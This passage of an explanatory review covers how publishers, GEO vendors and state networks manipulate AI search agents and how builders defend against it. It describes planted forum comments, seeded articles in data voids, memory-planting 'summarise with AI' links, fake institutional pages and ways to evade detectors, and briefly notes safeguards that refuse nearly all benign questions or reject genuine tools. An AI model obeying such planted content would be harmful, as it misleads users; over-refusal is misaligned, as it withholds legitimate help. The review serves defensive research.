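When the systems read whole Reddit threads instead of snippets, the added text was less than 4% of what they retrieved, but the invented name still appeared in 30–53% of the reports exposed to it. The rate also varied by topic. An invented roadside assistance service appeared in 45–100% of exposed reports, depending on the system, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in 0–30%.

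These results show influence in a simulated search. On the live web, the comment would work only if moderators left it up and the search engine indexed it. In the snippet test, the engine would also have to choose those particular words for the snippet, which seems unlikely for a comment deep in a long thread. The reports were written by a 2024 model, GPT-4o mini, and newer models may be harder to influence. The researchers didn't attack the two commercial agents because that would have meant publishing false content.

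After an early version of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements reported that people were already posting there to manipulate AI answers. Zhang and colleagues then simulated this kind of attack on 460 questions adapted from such communities. The search returned an altered snippet for 21.5% of the questions, and 10% of the reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist. Neither the moderators nor the researchers traced a real comment to an answer a user received.

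### Why an empty topic is easier to fill

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) first asked ten AI search tools, four Western and six Chinese, 120 questions and recorded which sites the tools cited. On average, eight of a tool's ten most-cited sites accepted posts from ordinary users. In April 2026, the team published nine articles on each of three topics on the live web, spread over nine such sites, and queried the tools daily for a week.

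The three topics were an invented engineering concept called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented keyboard, and a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers. The articles contained made-up names and figures that the researchers could recognise if they appeared in an answer.

| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a made-up detail |
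| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Programmer debate | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The percentages count only answers from the day a tool first cited an article on that topic, so they leave out tools that never cited one. Over the whole week, 17.5% of all answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated a detail. If the answers were split evenly between topics, the tools cited the articles in about 39% of answers on the concept, 9% on the keyboard and 5% on the debate.

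The table also shows that content can be cited without having much influence on the answer. Once Perplexity had found the articles on the invented concept, it cited them in 37% of its answers but never repeated a made-up detail. If a GEO firm reports only citations, its clients could be paying for content that barely affects what the answers say.

Articles are more likely to reach an agent when few other pages cover their subject. Suppose a search returns ten pages. If nine articles are the only ones on the subject, the agent will probably see them all. If they compete with 991 equally relevant pages, the chance that even one of them is among the ten is about 9%. An agent that does find one will probably also find pages that disagree with it, and its model will have learned something about the subject in training. For an invented concept, the agent has no other sources and no knowledge from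 training to check the articles against.

But the keyboard was just as new as the concept, and only three tools cited it, probably because the keyboard questions asked for buying advice, so it had to compete with real keyboards. Liu and colleagues don't settle on a single cause, because the topics differed in several ways. When they tried ten more invented topics, including a soy milk shop and a theme park, nine were picked up by at least one tool within a week. On average, about five of the ten tools cited each topic. No tool picked up the tenth topic, a scented storage box, apparently because the tools misread its name.

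Few people ask about something that doesn't exist, which limits the harm. The danger is greater if someone can also get people to ask about it, for example by starting a rumour on social media.

The choice of site mattered more than the number of articles. Liu and colleagues wrote matched pairs of articles about five little-known travel destinations, and put one on a site the tools often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site had the first visible effect. One rarely cited site needed 20 articles before any tool picked one up, and no tool cited any of the 40 articles on a self-hosted blog within a week. Burke's Substack post may therefore have helped her invented deodorant more than its own website did.

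The researchers took everything down after eleven days, but the Chinese tool Doubao was still citing the deleted articles four days later.

### What companies do to get recommended

Companies can buy this kind of publishing. Liu and colleagues paid a Chinese GEO vendor $14 to promote a fictitious imaging technique. Within 28 minutes, the vendor placed 13 posts on five sites, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated the made-up terms. This single test followed the process from payment to a changed answer, but it again used a topic with no competing content, and it can't show how often vendors succeed for clients with real competitors.

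A company can also promote itself by publishing a "best of" list that ranks its own product above competitors'. Such a list suits an agent because its title matches a request like "best earbuds" and its ranking is ready to copy. It is unclear how often these lists change a recommendation. When users were comparing products, the AI systems in Chen and colleagues' data mostly cited independent reviewers, so they should be less likely to cite a list on a company's own site. The same list might do better on a site that looks independent. The keyboard experiment suggests that even a cited list may have little effect on the answer.

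Other companies target an assistant's memory, the facts and preferences it keeps from one conversation to the next. A stored preference can affect every later answer, whereas a web page has to be selected in each new search. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant such preferences with buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request that includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

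Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found about 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 real companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the companies sold security products. Free tools made the buttons easy to add.

Microsoft's figures count attempts, and they are a minimum because they cover only links in email that Microsoft could see. They don't measure how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the preference or how many recommendations changed. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

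The evidence on AI-written content farms is about their volume. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, report data from DoubleVerify, a firm that measures online advertising. Monthly advertising requests from low-quality AI-written pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September, about 4.5 times as many. A page normally sends such a request when a visitor loads it and it has space for an advertisement. The number of these sites also grew more than fivefold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026.

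Flynn and Fischer connect the growth to brands and publishers competing to influence chatbots, but advertising requests don't show that agents read the pages. A site funded by advertising needs visitors, and it earns little from an agent that takes its facts without sending any. Many of these sites may therefore be conventional content farms with lower writing costs. The number of AI-written news and information sites is growing too. The ratings company NewsGuard had counted more than 3,000 by March 2026, up from about 2,000 earlier, according to Sadeghi (2026) in *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots*.

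### A classification of hostile content

Most of these companies want a sale or a citation, but some content is meant to make an agent act against its user. In *AI Agent Traps*, posted in late March 2026 according to Claw Times, Matija Franklin and four colleagues at Google DeepMind sort such content by the part of an agent's work that it attacks. The Decoder lists six targets: perception, reasoning, memory, action, the dynamics between agents, and the human supervisor.

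Several field and laboratory cases seem to fit this scheme. The text that Nestaas and colleagues hid from human readers on their camera pages would count as an attack on perception, and a planted preference as an attack on memory. A page that leads an agent to make a harmful payment would be an attack on action. A false claim could pass from one agent to others that trust it, or appear in a report worded so that a busy supervisor approves it.

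Franklin says that every type has "documented proof-of-concept attacks". These show that the attacks are possible, but they don't show how common the attacks are, because a proof of concept can come from a laboratory. The classification is more useful as a checklist for testing agents, since someone who tests only whether an agent resists hidden text could miss a preference planted weeks earlier.

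### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence AI at scale comes from Pravda, a network of more than 150 pro-Kremlin websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Some researchers believe it publishes mainly for language models, a tactic they call *LLM grooming*. The articles might enter a model's training data, or an agent might find them when it searches.

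In March 2025 NewsGuard published *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit of ten leading chatbots. The chatbots repeated false claims from the Moscow-based network 33% of the time. As evidence of intent, Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that people in Moscow had thought of influencing AI this way, but not that the network was built to do it.

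Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disagree in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. A *data void* is a topic on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else exists. The researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions in April 2025, repeating each from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while warning that the claim was unverified or disputed.

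All 34 answers that cited Pravda came from ten narrow questions, five of them adapted from NewsGuard's. The other three questions, about false claims that major media had widely debunked, produced none, though an even spread would have given them about eight. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they could find nothing better.

The gap between 33% and 5% comes at least partly from the questions. NewsGuard includes questions that assume a false claim is true, and questions written as if by someone who wants help spreading it. The company says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that it does this on purpose, because some real users behave this way. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of questions and that it counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Neither percentage estimates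 how often ordinary users see Pravda's claims.

Alyukov and colleagues are right that the problem seems confined to thinly covered topics, but their test can't rule out deliberate seeding. They expected successful grooming to produce citations on all kinds of questions, but the articles that Liu and colleagues deliberately seeded on the web also did best where nothing else existed. A propagandist who understood this would look for gaps in coverage, and Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing so.

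Citations can't show whether Pravda has changed what models learn in training. Alyukov and colleagues found 21 false answers, only four of which cited a Pravda link as support. The other 17 could have come from other pages, training data or a model's guess.

Later evidence also points to the supply of sources. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, found that chatbots repeated false pro-China claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. NewsGuard, which also published this audit, attributes the difference partly to the sources available in each language. This resembles the data-void explanation, although a state that controls the media can itself create the shortage.

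For the newest test, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked them about three quarters of the time, and they left a story unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, and Bing's failed to debunk the stories most of the time. State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Those sources may have misled the model, or the stories it got wrong may have had few good sources.

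Some AI developers have responded to the Pravda network, whether or not its articles succeed in influencing AI systems. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed the network's sites from its training data. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda's websites in March 2025, but The Decoder reports that the chatbot then drew on the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. The network may not have had to adapt, because its claims were available elsewhere.

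### What outsiders can't count

The number of failed attempts is the largest unknown. A post that no agent retrieves doesn't show up in any answer, so an investigator who finds 50 manipulated answers can't tell whether they came from 100 attempts or 5 million. GEO vendors know more about their own failed attempts but have little reason to publish them. Investigators may also miss the most skilful attempts, which look like ordinary articles. Liu and colleagues point out that an answer shows only the address of a cited page, not who owns the account or whether anyone paid for the post.

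Outsiders don't know what users ask, either. A Google spokesperson told NPR that its test questions were rare and unrepresentative. Even rare questions could produce many wrong answers on a large service. If one question in 10,000 concerned a planted story and a quarter of the answers to those questions were wrong, there would be 25 such errors per million questions, or 25,000 a day on a service that handled a billion questions daily.

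Least is known about how planted content affects agents' actions. These field studies examined citations and text, and none observed an agent buying a product or calling a tool because of planted content. The closest case is the copies of real shops that appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results. Customers lost money to them, but they made the purchases themselves.

Companies that run agents could answer some of these questions from their own records, which can include pages an agent retrieved but didn't cite. Alyukov and colleagues want them to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots. Complete records would show how often agents retrieve pages like Pravda's outside of tests, though not why someone wrote those pages.

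## Which defences work when producers adapt to them?

An agent's builder can filter out suspicious pages, penalise the sites that publish them, or change what the agent's selection policy rewards. Most tests of these defences use attacks that researchers wrote before the defence existed, so they measure how well it works before producers adapt. Producers who learn of a defence will look for whatever it misses.

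### Filters for false claims

Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Counter-GEO-Bench*, tested whether filters can keep false claims out of answers. They took 247 questions with five web pages each and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write two new versions of one of the five pages. One version polished the page for agents and kept its facts. The other was polished in the same way but made a false claim, backed by invented experts and studies. Three open-weight models then wrote answers from the five pages. An attack scored 1 if the answer asserted the false claim and 0.5 if the answer hedged it. With no defence, the average score was 55.7%.

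Existing safeguards hardly helped. IBM's Granite Guardian lowered the score to 54.0% and Meta's Llama Guard 3 lowered it to 52.5%. Both look for harmful text, and a fluent page that gives the wrong battery life contains none. A safeguard from Nvidia's NeMo toolkit has the model check whether its answer agrees with the pages it read, which doesn't help when the false claim came from those pages. With one of the three models, this safeguard refused nearly every question, including 98.4% of those without an attack.

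Zheng and colleagues then trained a small detector, C-GEO Guard, on pairs of honest and dishonest rewrites. It lowered the attack score to 29.2% and left the accuracy of other answers almost unchanged. It removed 10.3% of the passages in attacked searches, where only one page in five carried the false claim, but also 2.3% in clean searches and 2.2% where the rewrite was honest. Each search supplied about 11 passages, so if these mistakes are random, nearly a quarter of clean searches lose at least one honest passage. Other pages fill the gap, so users rarely notice, but the publisher may lose a citation.

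Zheng and colleagues also argue that a filter can strengthen an attack by removing honest passages that contradict the false claim. With Granite Guardian as the filter, 74 of Llama 4 Scout's answers got worse and 57 got better. But the filter removed only about 17 passages from the attacked searches, so most of those 131 changes must have another cause, probably variation between runs.

C-GEO Guard still worked, but less well, when the attacks changed. When GPT-5.5 wrote them from a separate set of instructions, the detector reduced their score by 32%, compared with 47% for the original attacks on the same model. None of these attacks were designed to evade the detector. Zheng and colleagues expect that editing by hand or changing the style could weaken it. A producer might also learn what it misses by trial and error, much as *AgenticGEO* learned an engine's preferences.

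### Detecting optimisation itself

Some defences target optimised pages whether or not the pages contain false claims. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, built one called GEO Defender. Its reranker is trained to place the original version of a page, and other relevant pages, above the optimised version. The LLM that writes the answer also receives written lessons about which sources to distrust. Across five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the share of answers that used the optimised page fell from 50.3% to 6.2%. The defence also worked, though less evenly, on four optimisation methods it was not trained on.

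A fixed warning in the prompt did much worse, with 47.0% of answers still using the optimised page. The warning also made GPT-5.5 use honest pages less.

However, the optimised pages in this test kept the facts of the originals. A shop that used AutoGEO to make an accurate page clearer would drop out of the answers just as a spammer would. Li and colleagues report that GEO Defender preserved 94% of the use of honest evidence, but that figure covers only pages that had not been optimised. They accept that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent and not in mechanism, which is a good reason to be wary of a defence that can detect only the mechanism.

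Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Flag*, measured the risk to honest pages more directly. They collected 1,200 unoptimised texts, some written by people and some by AI, and produced 2,000 optimised texts with eight families of methods. Many existing detectors seemed to respond more to AI writing than to optimisation. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, had a false-alarm rate 77 percentage points higher for unoptimised texts written by AI than for those written by people. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 99% of the texts made with one openly manipulative method but only 4% of those that people had optimised by hand. Producers could therefore try to evade such detectors by having people optimise their texts.

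Chu and colleagues used pairs of texts to train a better detector. They trained its score to rise when a text is optimised and to stay the same when an AI only corrects the grammar and phrasing. It classified 93.1% of 962 test texts correctly. The published rates imply that it wrongly flagged 14 of the 120 honest AI-written texts but only 2 of the 240 human-written ones, half of which an AI had polished. At those rates, a small firm that has an LLM draft its honest pages would be about 14 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one that pays a writer.

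False alarms matter more when most pages are honest. Chu and colleagues ran the detector on 10,095 pages that Google Search and Gemini had retrieved for 1,000 real queries, and it flagged 898 of them, or 8.9%. If a third of honest pages on the web are AI-written, as in the test, the detector would flag 4.4% of honest pages and 92% of optimised ones. About 5% of the retrieved pages would then be optimised, and nearly half of the 898 flags would be mistakes. The detector flagged 7.0% of pages last modified in 2024 and 16.4% of those last modified in 2026, but the growth of AI writing could explain part of that rise.

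Martinez says that builders who filter promotion strictly may hurt small publishers that are simply describing their products, while a loose filter favours whoever can produce the most content. He would judge a defence by the attacks it stops, its false alarms, and its effects on competition and the diversity of sources.

### Rules for publishers

A search engine can also penalise the site that publishes the content. Google's definition of spam already covered attempts to manipulate its systems "into ranking content highly". In May 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" (Schwartz, *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*). A site that breaks the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results.

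Enforcement usually lags behind such rules, as PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) points out. Google announced its policy on site reputation abuse in March 2024, began enforcing it manually that May, and was still developing automatic detection in 2025. Its work against paid links ran from the Penguin update in 2012 to the full use of a machine-learning system in December 2022. Google now also warns against "inauthentic mentions", such as fake praise for a product in blogs and forums. These are probably harder to detect than paid links, because a mention need not link to anything.

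Punishing the right party is also hard, since producers often publish on sites they don't own. Google can demote a spammer's shop, but it can't sensibly remove Reddit because of one comment. If it punished the product that the comment praised, a rival could post such comments to harm that product. A site's own moderators are better placed to act, but they miss things too. Zhang and colleagues recall an editor on Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went unnoticed for over a decade. Google's rules apply only to Google Search, so a post that fails there may still reach an agent that uses another search engine.

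An agent's builder can avoid the problem by blocking sites with user-generated content. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them in Co-STORM, one of the research systems they had attacked, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They warn that the score may not reflect the loss of things like first-hand experience. The block also excludes reviews by ordinary customers, which may be the only independent reviews of a small company's product. Producers could move to editable sites that aren't blocked.

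Screening individual comments would be fairer, but a common test for odd-looking text would tend to remove the real comments, because the planted ones were more fluent. Having an LLM check every retrieved page would raise the number of LLM calls by 33–61%, and Zhang and colleagues expect any trained classifier to lag behind new techniques.

### Why a platform may stop penalising

Xu and colleagues let the platform adapt too. In each of five rounds, a producer sees the platform's latest defence and uses AutoGEO to rewrite its pages. The platform compares the old and new pages, infers the producer's tactics and updates its defence. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite writes the answers.

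In one version, the platform labelled suspicious pages, moved them down the list and warned the model about them. On shopping questions, this defence had lost most of its effect by the second round. The rewrites contained more unsupported claims as the rounds went on. By the end, the pages were worse than the originals, and the answers were less useful than they would have been without any rewriting.

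A platform could respond with a heavier penalty, but the penalty also hits good pages that look manipulated. Xu and colleagues give every page a quality q and a level of manipulation m, and let the platform choose the strength α of its penalty on m. The best strength is

α* = max{0, (B − μ · β · ρ · σ_q · σ_m) / (Q + γ)}

The terms mean the following:

- B is how much visibility the producer's pages lose per unit of penalty when the penalty is small.
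- ρ is the correlation between quality and manipulation, and σ_q and σ_m measure how widely each varies between pages.
- β is how strongly the model rewards quality, and μ is how much the platform minds demoting good pages by mistake.
- Q is how quickly the effect of the penalty tails off as it grows, and γ is the platform's cost of intervening heavily.

The top of the fraction is therefore the benefit of a small penalty minus its harm to good pages. Suppose that B is 0.6, μ · β · σ_q · σ_m is 0.8, and Q + γ is 2. The best penalty then depends on the correlation:

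| Correlation ρ | Harm to good pages (0.8ρ) | Best penalty α* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.75 or more, the platform does best by imposing no penalty. High correlations are plausible because careful authors and spammers both use clear headings, statistics and quotations. Producers can also raise the correlation by optimising pages that are already good, and in the model they often prefer to do so.

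The formula is an approximation for small penalties, and it holds everything except the correlation fixed. The best penalty can be above zero even when quality and manipulation are perfectly correlated. If B were 0.9, for example, it would be 0.05.

### Paying for checkable facts

A platform that only penalises manipulation gives producers no reason to improve their content. Xu and colleagues therefore add a reward for verifiable content, which they call VCR. The platform counts the facts that a rewrite makes easier to find, as long as the earlier version of the page supports them. In their example, a rewritten page about earbuds gets credit for highlighting the 8-hour battery life, the sweat resistance and the weight of each bud. "Expert-recommended" and "industry-leading" get no credit because the earlier version doesn't support them, and they also add to suspicion.

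The credit is

r = λ · min(c_max, c_n · n)

where n is the number of supported facts, c_n is the credit for each, c_max is the most that a page can earn, and λ is the strength of the reward. The platform subtracts this credit from a suspicion score, which depends on how large the edit was and how closely it matches the producer's known tactics. Say the earbuds page has a suspicion score of 0.40, each fact earns 0.10, the cap is 0.25 and λ is 1. The three facts bring the score down to 0.15. A rival page with the same polish and no new facts stays at 0.40 and appears lower in the list that the model reads. The platform also warns the model about the tactics it has found, but it removes no pages.

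Xu and colleagues compared the reward with the prompt warning, with removing suspicious pages outright, and with deleting typical GEO phrases. They report two percentages and their sum. One is the share of the rewritten pages' visibility that the defence takes away, and the other is the change in the producer's visibility compared with never rewriting. For shopping questions, the results after five rounds were:

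| Defence | Visibility taken away | Producer's change | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt warning | 2.7 | −2.0 | 0.7 |
| Hard rejection | 50.2 | −50.8 | −0.6 |
| Keyword removal | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Reward for verifiable content | 14.4 | 2.2 | 16.6 |

Hard rejection suppressed manipulation but left producers with half the visibility they would have had without rewriting. The reward had the highest sum in all nine combinations of three question sets and three models, beating the best alternative by an average of 12.1 points.

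But the sum is an odd way to judge a defence. If g₀ is the producer's visibility before any rewriting, g_a its visibility after rewriting with no defence, and g_d its visibility with the defence, the two parts add up to

(g_a − g_d)/g_a + (g_d − g₀)/g₀ = g_d · (1/g₀ − 1/g_a)

This measure is positive only when rewriting would raise visibility without a defence, so a defence that convinced producers to leave their pages alone would score zero. The table implies that, without a defence, the rewrites made under the reward would have raised visibility by about 19%, and those made under the warning by less than 1%. Much of the reward's lead therefore comes from what producers wrote rather than from how much the platform limited their gains.

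That is a success only if the rewrites were better for readers, and they seem to have been slightly better. An LLM judge scored the pages about 5% higher under the reward than under the warning, and the answers about 3% higher.

Xu and colleagues ran two further tests of how producers might game the reward. In the first, they told the producer the rule and let it optimise against that rule. The sum fell but stayed far above the result for the prompt warning, because the most effective way to game the rule was to bring out more checkable facts. In the second, the producer created an outside "support page" to back up its inventions. When the platform checked claims against that page, it missed many of the fabrications. Checking a page against its own earlier version avoids this problem, because the producer can't change that version afterwards.

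However, the reward depends on whether the earlier version of a page supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, so a patient producer can put a false battery life in the first version and earn credit for it in the second. An honest maker that fits a better battery and updates its page can't earn credit for the new figure, because the earlier version doesn't support it. New publishers are also at a disadvantage, because a new page has no earlier version and so can't earn the reward.

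The simulation also has only one platform and one group of producers, with no rival agents or paid placement. The sum gives producers and users equal weight. On shopping questions, hard rejection does better once the platform puts more than about 60% of the weight on suppressing manipulation. The thresholds for the other two question sets are 57% and 53%. The builder of a medical agent might well choose a weight that high.

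### Reputation and provenance

An agent can judge a text's *provenance*, the record of who published it and where it came from, instead of the text itself. TrustRank did this by following links from vetted sites. Google still generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site, which gives others a reason to pay to publish on an established site.

Google handles rented reputation differently by region. Outside the European Economic Area, it can penalise the rented pages. Inside the area, it may rank those pages separately from the host site. PPC Land reports that the European Commission has been investigating Google's policy on rented reputation since November 2025. Separate ranking looks like the better defence because it removes the borrowed advantage without adding a punishment, so a mistake does less harm to an honest publisher.

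Producers can also fake a reputation. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) placed false pages in the search results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and tested 13 models. Text hidden from human readers rarely worked. Hidden commands succeeded 0.3% of the time on average, and hidden false evidence succeeded 2.4% of the time. A single page that imitated an institution, with a plausible web address and invented credentials, got its product recommended in 14.2% of cases. An agent could catch many such pages by checking the address against a list of real institutions, but producers would then have more reason to rent or hijack a real institution's address.

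Citations are a weak substitute for provenance, because a producer can publish a claim on one site and cite it from another. Chu and colleagues rated 69% of the citations on their flagged pages as hard to verify, either because the source had little editorial accountability or because it was inaccessible. They didn't check the citations on unflagged pages, so it is unclear whether optimised pages are worse in this respect.

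Systems based on reputation disadvantage new publishers most. TrustRank, for example, gave no trust to sites that nobody linked to. An entry fee or deposit could let newcomers in without a reputation, but small publishers would find it hardest to afford.

### Agreement between sources

An agent that compares several sources is harder to fool with one page. In *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), a language model marks every pair of retrieved pages that contradict each other, and the agent keeps the largest set of pages with no contradictions, giving more weight to reliable ones. Suppose that seven pages put a battery's life at six hours and three planted pages put it at ten. The seven pages form the largest consistent set, so the agent discards the three planted ones. The method guarantees protection against a limited number of corrupted pages if the model detects contradictions well enough.

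Producers can respond by planting more pages. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, three false pages that seemed independent succeeded in 24.8% of cases on average, and in 37.2% when they also cited one another. Success grew with the number of distinct sources, but repeating the same source had little effect. A GEO vendor like the one Liu and colleagues hired will post on several sites for a small fee. An agent should therefore count independent owners instead of web addresses, although producers can easily hide who owns a site.

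Checking for agreement also fails when no honest source covers the subject. If three planted pages praise an invented keyboard, no honest page contradicts them, and the largest consistent set may include all three. Requiring support from several established sources would exclude the invented keyboard, but it would also exclude a real one from a new company. It would also exclude a lone source that is right, such as the first customer to report a dangerous battery.

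### Variety among agents

An attack that fools an agent using one model may fail against an agent using another. In Chen and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded in 31.4% of cases against Gemini 3 Flash, 0.8% against GPT-5.4 mini and none against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even the three more similar models in *Counter-GEO-Bench* often disagreed, and all three fully accepted the false claim on only 17.2% of the questions. An agent that asked several models and treated disagreement as a warning could catch some attacks, but it would use several times as much computing. Producers would then target preferences that the models share, which are common in the choice of software tools.

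The same variety makes it hard to transfer defences from one model to another. Chen and colleagues tested the standard setup of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents. The setup made attacks on two models less successful but made Gemini 3 Flash more vulnerable to fake institutions. Developers who replace an agent's model may have to test all of the agent's defences again.

Some of the resistance may also come from rejecting unfamiliar things in general. In a small additional test on add-ons for agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the genuine OpenClaw in 8 of 10 cases with no attack, while GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 accepted invented add-ons in 17 of 18 cases. A model can therefore have a low attack rate and still often reject honest newcomers.

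A builder could also deliberately vary its policy, for instance by choosing at random among several ranking rules. Random rules can discourage gaming in theory, though a builder is always tempted to drop them. In practice, a large producer could write a page for each likely rule, while a small one would have to guess which rule to write for.

### Telling producers the rule

Once producers know how a defence works, it holds up best if the easiest way to satisfy it also helps readers. This was roughly true of the reward for verifiable facts, which still worked after the producer learned the rule. But producers can get past a detector of writing style without helping readers, by changing the style and keeping the false claim. Zheng and colleagues released C-GEO Guard only to people who acknowledge that it is for defensive research, but a determined producer could train a similar detector and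 test its pages against it.

Secrecy also has drawbacks, because honest producers guess wrongly and well-connected ones learn more than the rest. A builder could compromise by publishing what it rewards and keeping the details of its detectors private. A small shop would then know what to put on its page without hiring a GEO firm, and a spammer would learn little about avoiding detection.

Producers also need to know when a defence has been used against them. When Google penalises a site under its site reputation policy, it notifies the owner, who can appeal. When a filter drops a passage just before the model writes its answer, no one notifies the publisher, so an honest one may never learn that it has something to appeal.

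## How may the market for agent-targeted content develop?

*Agent-targeted content* is content written, formatted or sold mainly for AI agents to read. Agent builders mostly treat it as something to filter, but publishers and advertisers have begun to buy and sell it. Advertisers pay publishers to put text in front of agents, and AI companies pay publishers to use their pages.

### Advertisements that only bots see

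On 28 July 2026, TIME began showing ads to AI agents. A month earlier it had started converting its pages to markdown, a plain-text format without design or images. According to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, the advertising technology firm Mobian writes each ad as a set of questions and answers about a brand, and TIME places one on a page. The first buyers included Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute, a professional body. TIME charges a premium but hasn't disclosed the price.

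Schmalbach (2026), in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, requested one TIME article under different browser and crawler names. When his program identified itself as Chrome, Safari or Google's crawler, TIME sent the normal page of about 303,000 bytes. When it identified itself as a crawler from Anthropic or Perplexity, or as the one that feeds ChatGPT's search index, TIME sent a markdown copy of about 13,000 bytes. TIME refused two other OpenAI crawlers. The markdown version of a list of inventions included a series of answers about Ally Bank, written in the bank's own marketing language and labeled as sponsored. The normal page for that list didn't mention the bank.

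Oasy, an Amsterdam startup, sells a similar service for other publishers. Publishers pay nothing, and advertisers pay for every thousand times bots load the text, according to The Media Copilot's *Can publishers sell ads to bots?* (2026). The outlet discloses that it runs Oasy on its own site. Oasy's co-founder, Choy Travers, compares the product to a motorway billboard, because advertisers know the ad was seen but can't prove who bought something because of it.

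Neither company guarantees that an agent will use the text. Mobian measures success by asking AI search engines the questions in the advertisement and tracking how visibly, favourably and accurately the engines describe the brand. This could overstate the effect, since customers may ask other questions.

TIME's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, argues that an agent's visit may be worth more than a person's because the agent keeps what it reads. His evidence, reported in The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026), is that AI services visit some articles more often than they cite them. But if TIME's citation count comes from a sample of prompts, it misses most of the answers that users see, which alone could explain the gap.

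### Is it cloaking?

Less than two weeks after the launch became public, Perplexity, which is also one of TIME's licensing partners, said it had blocked TIME's advertisements from influencing its agents. According to Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’*, a Perplexity spokesman called such advertising "deceptive" and warned that publishers who used it risked a lower trust score in the company's index. Perplexity didn't explain how it defines deception. Rob Derow of the consultancy BCG X had warned earlier that AI companies might come to see the practice as "cloaking," a word that The Media Copilot says Perplexity has also used.

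TIME's practice fits the plain definition of cloaking, since it serves some machines text that people don't see. Search spammers used cloaking to mislead a search engine about the page its users would land on, whereas TIME sends Google's crawler the same page it sends people. The practice harms an assistant's users in a different way, because someone who follows a citation to check a claim about Ally Bank will land on a page where the claim doesn't appear.

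The sellers reply that they label everything. Howard calls the format "the most transparent and cleanest way" to give a crawler the information. Oasy also keeps the label and the message in one short block. Retrieval systems cut pages into blocks before passing them to a model, so this stops them from retrieving the message without its label. The model can still leave the label out when it writes the answer, and Travers holds the AI companies responsible if that happens.

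An advertisement also loses value if agents take its label into account, much as the "sponsored" tag reduced sales in the mock shop. If agents ignore the label, the advertisement works, but the label protects nobody. The sellers have not shown that agents both read the label and use the text in a way that the user can recognise as advertising.

### Selling prominence, and pages for machines

TIME offers the advertisements as part of a broader GEO service, based on what it has learned about where AI search engines get their information and when TIME appears in their answers. TIME is selling the prominence with agents that it earned through its journalism. It resembles the magazine that rents out a section of its site, though TIME keeps control of the page and labels the client's text. Mobian's chief executive, Jonah Goodhart, says that a brand that influences ChatGPT is "influencing potentially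 all of ChatGPT".

Other publishers are reformatting their content without selling advertisements in it. Guaglione (2026), in *USA Today Co. is reformatting content to attract more AI licensing deals*, reports that the newspaper group is testing several formats, including markdown, and recording which bots visit. Much of the work is in page templates and metadata, so readers probably won't notice it. Mobian estimates that about 15% of brands already publish markdown pages.

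Agents need less computation to read a short page, and TIME's markdown copy was about one twenty-third the size of the original. But it is still unclear whether markdown makes a page more visible, and any advantage would probably shrink as rivals adopted the format. A dishonest publisher could also use a separate version for agents to make claims that its human readers would challenge. Agents could guard against this by occasionally requesting a page as an ordinary browser and comparing the two versions. Researchers suggested the same check for search crawlers in 2005.

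### How much of the traffic comes from agents?

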